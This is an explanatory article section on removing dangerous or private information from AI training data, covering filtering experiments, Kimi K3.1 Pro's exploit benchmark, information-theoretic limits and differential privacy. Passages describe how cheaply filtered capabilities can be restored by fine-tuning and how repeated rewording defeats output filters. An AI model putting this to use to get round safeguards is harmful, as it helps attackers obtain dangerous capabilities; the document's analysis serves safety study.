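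A developer with a poor classifier can set it to remove anything that looks even faintly medical. This removes nearly all of the medical text and a lot of harmless text, but some harmless text remains. Larger models should cope better with this loss because they can learn the harmless subjects from less text, so greater capability helps the developer in this respect. But the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

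Timing mattered too. Starting the filter partway through training made it far less effective than filtering from the beginning.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell medical words from other words. Small models trained with token filtering did worse on this test than unfiltered ones, but larger filtered models nearly caught up. They still did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to have learned to recognise medical words as unfamiliar without learning much about medicine.

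Rathi and Radford warn that the overall trend could reverse in much larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from a few documents it finds with a search tool. They want other researchers to test filtering on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Viral proteins and their relatives

Proteins make it easier to study what a model learns from related data, because researchers can measure how closely two proteins resemble each other. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as other language models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49 million protein sequences.

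Researchers trained some models without the 434,907 viral sequences, which made up less than 1% of the data. For other models, they also removed about 1.9 million non-viral sequences that closely resembled a viral one. A model could still use these similar sequences to work out what viral proteins look like without the viral ones.

The table shows how much worse the filtered models were at filling in viral proteins they had not seen. The units are nats, a logarithmic measure of prediction error.

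| Parameters | Extra error without viral proteins | Further error without their relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

An extra error of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model. The gap grew with every increase in model size, as it had for medicine.

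The last column matters most for the leakage view. Removing the relatives made almost no difference to the smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it caused about a third of the total damage. The larger models must have been using the relatives to predict viral proteins, which the smallest models could hardly do. But the researchers could find and remove the relatives, and the wider filter hardly affected predictions for non-viral proteins. It is much harder to find every passage related to an idea in ordinary text.

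### Predicting mutations

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. They hid one amino acid in a protein and compared the probability the model gave to the original, $a$, with the probability it gave to the mutant, $b$:

$$s = \log p(b \mid \text{rest of the protein}) - \log p(a \mid \text{rest of the protein}).$$

A low score means the model rates the mutant as implausible, which is often a sign that the mutation is harmful. The researchers compared the models' ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

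The smallest filtered and unfiltered models did about equally well on viral proteins. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation rose by 0.196. The correlation for models trained without viral proteins, but with their relatives, rose by 0.071. The filtered models therefore got

$$\frac{0.071}{0.196} \approx 36\%$$

of the improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins they got 99% of it. Filtering therefore took away most of what the larger models would have gained on viruses, but they still improved without having seen a single viral protein.

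How much the models could work out seems to depend on what they were asked to predict. Filtering harmed predictions of fitness, such as how well a virus with a given mutation multiplies, more than it harmed predictions of stability, meaning whether the protein keeps its shape. This is probably because proteins fold according to the same chemistry in every organism, so a model can learn about stability from other proteins, while a virus's fitness depends more on how that virus lives. If so, stability is more like a fact that can be deduced, and fitness is more like one that people have to find out by experiment. However, only a handful of the viral experiments measured stability.

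Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the extra error in the largest model trained without viral proteins. In the mutation test, filtering cut the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for influenza's family. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering can't remove an ability that a model wouldn't have developed anyway, so the small effect on influenza doesn't show that the filtered model had worked out how influenza proteins behave. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so part of any difference between sizes could be due to chance.

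### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Larger filtered models were more expensive to retrain on the missing proteins. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences until they performed as well as unfiltered ones. The smallest models caught up almost immediately, while the largest needed $47 to $79 of computing. The largest model learned faster per training step than the smaller ones, but it started further behind the unfiltered models.

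Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered with fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their original training. This conflicts less with the protein result than it seems to, because their larger models had also trained on more text, which makes any given amount of fine-tuning a smaller share. The protein models had all trained on the same amount, regardless of size.

In both cases, recovery is cheap compared with training a model from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right documents could undo the filtering of training data for O'Brien and colleagues' biology model for about $50. At these prices, finding the documents may be harder than paying for the computing.

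### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a comparison for a model hundreds of times larger than any of these. On the Kimi blog, it describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's main training. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the new model because, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), it did not want open-weight models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

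Moonshot tested how the removal affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to run code of its choice on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

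All four scores are whole numbers of twenty-firsts (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test probably has 21 tasks. In that case, removing the data cost the model two tasks, which could easily be luck. The ten tasks it gained over K3 are much less likely to be. As in the mutation test, one can work out how much of the improvement survived the removal:

$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 83\%.$$

A simpler explanation for this result is that the model already had some security knowledge, so it isn't proof that a very capable model can work out what a developer has removed. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training, a late part of the main training that uses more selected text, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Whatever the model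 had learned about security before those stages was still in its parameters, and more practice at general programming could have made it better at using that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering is much less effective when it starts late also supports this explanation.

The ability to exploit a known flaw is also unusually hard to filter out. The model was given the source code containing the flaw, so it needed to read the program, guess what was wrong, and keep testing until something worked. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks because its customers want a model that can program. Even a model that had never read about hacking might get quite far on this test.

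The comparison is still useful because few companies publish results with and without their own filter. We would learn more if Moonshot trained a model of this size from scratch without security-related text.

### A wider gap and greater ability

As models grow, filtered ones can fall further behind unfiltered ones and still learn more about the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford's error curves show how. Suppose that error on medical text falls with training compute $C$ as

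$$L_{\text{unfiltered}} = A\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = B\,C^{-b}, \qquad 0 < b < a.$$

Both errors fall as compute increases, but the filtered models' error falls more slowly. To find the slowdown, set the filtered error at compute $C$ equal to the unfiltered error at compute $C_0$ and solve for $C_0$:

$$C_0 = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a}, \qquad S = \frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1 - b/a}.$$

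Both $S$ and $C_0$ grow with $C$. With the invented values $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, giving both models 100 times as much compute cuts the unfiltered model's error by 37% and the filtered model's by 21%. The slowdown becomes ten times larger, but the filtered model also knows more medicine. It now knows as much as an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before.

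On this view, filtering delays an ability. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold every year (again an invented figure), a 30-fold slowdown would put a filtered model about two and a half years behind an unfiltered one, because $4^{2.45} \approx 30$. The delay would lengthen as models grew, but it would not last forever. This fits O'Brien's expectation that aggressive filtering will work for a time and then fail. However, the curves cover only small models and medical text, which is too limited to forecast a date from, and they don't measure what a model can do if it reasons at length.

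Filtered models can also improve without getting larger. Maiwald and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter model that had seen neither viral proteins nor their relatives, and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score without fine-tuning. On a second set of experiments, it closed only 33%. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so its lead shrank only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.091. Still, the filtered model became much better at a task the filter was meant to make it bad at, and it learned only from data the filter allowed.

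### Models trained only on old text

A filtered model may improve with size because it learns more from forbidden text the filter missed, because it makes better use of related data, or because it reasons better. The medical experiments can't separate these causes. Maiwald and colleagues could mostly rule out missed text, since a public database labels which proteins are viral, but their models don't reason in steps. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at naming hidden cities and functions, which suggests that stronger models draw more conclusions from scattered hints, but the researchers had made sure the hints were sufficient.

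A more direct test would be to train a language model only on text written before a chosen date, then ask it about later discoveries. No document from before that date can report those discoveries, so if the documents are dated correctly and the model gives the right answer, it must have derived the answer or guessed it.

By 1845, for example, astronomers had published tables showing that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. From those tables and Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. A model trained on text up to 1845 would have the same premises. By contrast, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 when he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria in a dish. A model trained on text up to 1927 would have had little reason to pick out that mould from thousands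 of others. If a model could find Neptune but not penicillin, that would support the distinction between deducible facts and facts that people learn by experiment.

Le Verrier's next prediction shows why good reasoning isn't always enough. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. A model trained on text up to 1860 might well predict Vulcan. An attacker who relies on a filtered model's deductions would likewise need experiments to find out which of its plausible conclusions are true.

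The test has three problems. Old books often survive in later editions, with introductions and footnotes that reveal later events. There is also far less text from before 1845 than on the modern web, so the model would be weaker than current ones and might fail only because it reasons badly. Finally, the person asking the questions knows the answers and may reveal them. Asking whether an unseen planet is disturbing Uranus, for example, gives the model much of the discovery.

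A more recent cut-off would leave enough text to train a strong model, but fewer later discoveries to ask about, and early drafts or conference talks may have revealed some of those before the cut-off. The most informative experiment for scrubbing would be to train models of several sizes on the same pre-cut-off text, give each one time to reason, and check whether the larger ones derive more of the discoveries that, like Neptune, could be inferred from evidence already available.

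## What can be guaranteed

If a model trained on filtered data fails a test, a better model may still pass it. But some limits are proven mathematically, so they hold for every learner, however capable. Information theory limits how often anyone can guess a target from the remaining data. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on one person's data. Neither covers every kind of target or controls what people do with a model's answers.

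### A limit on every guesser

Suppose the target $X$ is which of 1,024 equally likely districts somebody lives in. Its entropy $H(X)$ is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the answer, here $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Let $D$ be the data left after scrubbing. The mutual information between $X$ and $D$ is the number of bits by which reading $D$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$, on average:

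$$I(X;D) = H(X) - H(X \mid D).$$

Here $H(X \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for a reader who makes perfect use of $D$. The data don't help if the mutual information is 0, and they determine the district if it is 10.

Now suppose a developer trains a model $M$ on $D$, and somebody uses the model to make a guess $G$. If $M$ depends on $X$ only through $D$, and $G$ depends on $X$ only through $M$, then

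$$I(X;G) \le I(X;M) \le I(X;D).$$

This is the data processing inequality. Training can lose information about the district or make it easier to use, but it can't create any. To prove the second step, split the information in $D$ and $M$ together in two ways:

$$I(X;D,M) = I(X;D) + I(X;M \mid D) = I(X;M) + I(X;D \mid M).$$

Someone who already has $D$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $M$, so $I(X;M \mid D) = 0$. The chain rule then gives $I(X;D) = I(X;M) + I(X;D \mid M)$. The last term can't be negative, so $I(X;M)$ is at most $I(X;D)$. The same argument applies to the first step.

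Fano's bound turns this into a minimum rate of wrong guesses. Imagine somebody who has heard the guess and wants to find the true district. They first ask whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $P$, they need at most $\log_2 N$ more bits to pick out the right one of the $N$ districts. Therefore

$$H(X \mid G) \le 1 + P \log_2 N.$$

The left side equals $\log_2 N - I(X;G)$, which by the data processing inequality is at least $\log_2 N - I(X;D)$. Rearranging gives

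$$P \ge 1 - \frac{I(X;D) + 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

With 2 bits left in the data, every guesser is wrong at least $1 - 3/10 = 70\%$ of the time. With 8 bits left, the minimum error rate is 10%.

The true error rate is often much higher than the bound. If the data narrow everyone's home to four districts, they contain 8 bits and a guesser is wrong 75% of the time. If the data instead give the exact district for 80% of people and no information about the rest, they still contain 8 bits on average, but a guesser is wrong only about 20% of the time. The bound applies to the average error rate across people, so it can hold even when most people have no protection.

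The guarantee also covers only a single guess. An attacker who has narrowed the answer to four districts and can visit them all will find the right one.

### A model's other knowledge counts as data

The bound fails if the model or its user knows something relevant that $D$ leaves out. Suppose a tool replaces each city in a set of medical notes with a random code, so that a patient lives in City 50337. The notes alone reveal nothing about which city that is. A separate file that matches codes to cities reveals nothing about the patient. Together they give the answer. If $K$ is everything else the guesser knows, the relevant quantity is

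$$I(X;D,K) = I(X;K) + I(X;D \mid K),$$

and here both $I(X;D)$ and $I(X;K)$ are zero while the total is the full entropy of the target.

In the hook-turn comment, $K$ was what GPT-4 had learned about Australian roads. In general, $K$ includes the rest of the training data, the prompt and anything the model finds with a search tool. The bound is therefore easy to apply to a small table with known probabilities but almost impossible to apply to the web.

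Testing with a model can show that information remains available, but not that it has been removed. If a model names the right one of 1,024 equally likely districts 90% of the time, Fano's bound implies that it had at least 8 bits of information about the district. If it fails, a better model may still be able to infer the district.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out a related way that descriptions of filtered models can mislead. If a developer removes a batch of harmful documents, and the remaining data were drawn independently of that batch, the trained model has zero mutual information with it. This means only that the model doesn't depend on those particular documents. It may still know a good deal about the subject from the remaining data.

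### No bound for deducible facts

If the target $X$ follows from the remaining data $D$, then $H(X \mid D) = 0$ and the data contain all 10 bits of the target. Fano's formula then gives a lower bound on the error that is below zero, so it guarantees no protection. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the target is to work out from the data.

For example, suppose a company picks two secret prime numbers, multiplies them into a 600-digit number, and publishes only the product. The product determines both primes, so the company has published all the information needed to find them. But trying possible divisors one after another would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The secret is safe only as long as nobody has a fast enough method, and mathematicians have repeatedly found faster ones.

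Removing a deducible fact from training data only makes it harder to recover. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Cryptographers have spent decades estimating how much computing it takes to factor large numbers, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much reasoning it takes to derive a dangerous formula from a chemistry course. The effort required also falls as models improve.

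Removal can still hide the result of an experiment. If only one of 1,024 equally plausible recipes works and every trace of the experiments is gone, even a perfect reasoner will pick a wrong one 99.9% of the time.

### Differential privacy

It is rarely possible to measure how much information about a target remains, but a developer can control how much a model depends on any one record. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

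$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely one record can make any result. A second parameter, $\delta$, allows for rare results that exceed this limit, and developers set it close to zero.

Suppose an attacker studies the finished model to find out whether the developer used your record. By Bayes' rule,

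$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{model} \mid \text{record used}]}{\Pr[\text{model} \mid \text{record not used}]}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the last fraction is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the odds can rise by at most a factor of 2.72. An attacker who was 50% sure beforehand ends up at most 73% sure, and one who was 1% sure ends up at most 2.7% sure. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. The factor is 7.4 for $\varepsilon = 2$ and nearly 3,000 for $\varepsilon = 8$. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less.

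The guarantee holds whatever people later do to the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. They can question the model, fine-tune it on other text or combine it with other datasets without changing the limit on your record's influence. This resembles the data processing inequality, but it doesn't require anyone to specify what the attacker knows.

### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, each example in a batch produces a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's prediction of that example. The training program averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the parameters. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, which is one way a model comes to memorise it.

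Private training changes this in two ways. The program first clips each gradient, shrinking it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer. It then adds random noise to the sum. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size, the parameters $\theta$ change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right).$$

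The noise $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in every direction. One example can move the sum by at most $C$, so if $\sigma$ is near 1, the noise is about as large as the most that example can contribute. A pattern in thousands of examples moves the sum much further than the noise does, so the model can still learn it.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch and $\sigma$ of about 0.61. These settings give $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence.

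The batches are huge so that their combined gradients are large relative to the noise. Noise is added to every parameter, and over a billion parameters its total length is about $0.61 \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 19{,}000$ times $C$. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences can add up to at most 1,000 times $C$, so the noise would overwhelm what the model was supposed to learn. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to trade off computing, privacy and performance in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Their main practical advice is to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without privacy.

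### The cost in performance

The table shows percentage scores for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy), and the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Continuing everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

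Google estimates that VaultGemma is about five years behind ordinary models. The loss was greatest on trivia, perhaps because many of those facts appear in only a few documents. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the data and most of the design of Gemma 2, while Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI topics, most of them too recent for the model to know. They then asked it to write articles on those topics and had another model check each claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. After private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$, 31.6% were correct, compared with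 32.9% before any fine-tuning, a difference that could be chance. Privately trained models often stated false facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn. In further tests, they learned a fact only if it recurred several times.

A developer can save money by using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, described how companies can do this with their own data and the software used to train VaultGemma. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The model keeps anything it memorised from the web beforehand, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security.

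### Facts in many records

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or a few pages of text. According to the model's announcement (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), this means the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it generally does learn a fact that appears in many.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the formula for groups. If $c$ records together contain a secret, removing all of them can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to

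$$e^{\varepsilon c}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is 7.4 for one sequence, about 400 for three and 485 million for ten. If a sister, a friend and a lawyer each write about somebody's divorce, the guarantee for that secret is weak. Repetition in the training data has the same effect, because each copy of a document counts as a separate record, and Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when a developer knows which data belong to whom, but this is usually impossible on the open web.

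Tests of VaultGemma gave very different results depending on how common the passages were. Google gave the model the openings of about a million training passages and found none that it could complete from memory. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection, and the model reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice the size and was trained without differential privacy, reproduced 10.9%. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data. Both VaultGemma results are compatible with its differential privacy guarantee.

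For general knowledge, this limit is deliberate, because developers want a private model to learn what many documents have in common.

### Why no useful release protects everyone

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger standard for databases: nobody should be able to use one to learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

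One published example of the problem uses the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her height is a secret, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone reveals little about her height. But if a statistics office then publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can work it out. This is possible even if Gross is not in the office's database, so removing her record would not prevent it.

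The proof makes such a clue for any useful release. A useful release teaches its readers something they could not have predicted, so someone who has the database can turn those lessons into a random-looking string of bits, $r$. Let $y$ be a secret of the same length, also written in bits. The clue is

$$z = y \oplus r,$$

where $\oplus$ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the secret is 0110 and $r$ is 1011, the clue is 1101. To anyone without the release, $r$ could be any string, so the clue is useless. Anyone with the release can compute $r$, compare it with the clue and recover 0110. If the release is noisy, an error-correcting code lets the attacker reconstruct $r$ from an approximate version of the answers.

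The proof's main condition is that the release contains several times as many unpredictable bits as the secret. Dwork and Naor admit that their attacker is contrived, since real attackers seldom find such a perfect clue. But milder versions of the attack are common, as when a model infers someone's illness from patterns in other people's records.

Differential privacy therefore offers a relative guarantee. Your secret may come out, but it would have been nearly as likely to come out if you had withheld your record. An insurer who consults the database would be about as likely to cover you either way. This is a good reason to let a hospital use your record, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will guess your illness. Privacy law can be broader. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy regulators treat inferences about consumers as personal information when a business uses them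 to build a profile.

### Geo-indistinguishability

Differential privacy works poorly for somebody who wants to send a location to an app and get a list of nearby restaurants. The dataset is then a single record, and the definition would require the app to receive nearly the same thing whether the user was in Paris or London. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, solved this by letting the protection depend on distance. For any two locations $x$ and $x'$, and any set $Z$ of reported locations, they require

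$$\Pr[Z \mid x] \le e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')} \Pr[Z \mid x'],$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two. Nearby places produce almost the same reports, so the app can't tell them apart with much confidence. Distant places may produce quite different ones.

To meet this condition, a phone adds random noise before it sends the location. The probability density of reporting point $w$ from the true location $x$ is

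$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\pi} e^{-\varepsilon d(x,w)},$$

so small errors are more likely than large ones, but no error is impossible. An error that never exceeds 100 m gives no such guarantee, since a single report rules out everywhere further away.

Suppose a user wants a reported location to change the odds between any two places 200 m apart by at most a factor of 2. Then $\varepsilon = \ln 2 / 200$, or about 0.0035 per metre, and the reported location is on average $2/\varepsilon \approx 580$ m from the true one. For places 1 km apart, the factor can reach $2^5 = 32$. The app can still find restaurants in the right part of Paris if it searches a slightly wider area.

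Repeated reports from one place weaken the protection, as with the simple noise on running distances. After $n$ reports with independent noise, $\varepsilon$ becomes $n\varepsilon$, so ten reports from home raise the factor at 200 m from 2 to as much as 1,024. Andrés and colleagues expected that adding noise to a whole set of locations together would work better than adding it to each location separately.

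An attacker with outside knowledge can still work out an exact location from a vague one. For example, an attacker might know that somebody is at an airport but not which one. Any location report accurate enough to find a nearby restaurant reveals the city, and if the city has only one airport, the attacker knows exactly where the person is.

### What deleting data cannot control

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which keeps particular data out of a model, from suppression, which keeps particular content out of its answers. They argue that people often ask for removal when they want suppression. Retraining a model without certain files achieves removal but doesn't guarantee suppression.

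One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, the model can draw a recognisable one.

Even without a guarantee, removing information from training data can make some outputs, such as a random password, extremely unlikely. The argument against a guarantee is stronger for a cartoon character or a toxic molecule, because the remaining data make those outputs much more likely.

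A filter on the model's answers can block a deducible fact however the model reached it. Companies can also screen prompts. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so somebody must keep the information that others wanted removed. Facebook, for example, once asked people to upload their intimate pictures so that it could find and remove copies. Privacy law sometimes accepts suppression without deletion. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled that Google could meet requests to remove links from search results by hiding them in its European versions, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

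Filters also make mistakes, and attackers can keep trying. Suppose, generously, that a filter catches 99% of harmful answers and that its errors are independent. Someone who rewords a question 100 times has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 3%, as long as the attacker can't open another account. Limits on access can therefore add far more protection than a slightly better filter.

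None of this controls what people do with harmless answers. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks about one ordinary reaction. No filter could recognise that question as dangerous without knowing what the user already has. Usage policies and licences can forbid this, and a company that knows who its customers are has some chance of enforcing them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, since no method will give perfect results.

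The original developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a filter or close a user's account. Anyone who runs the model would have to add such controls, and a person who wants the forbidden answer has no reason to add them.
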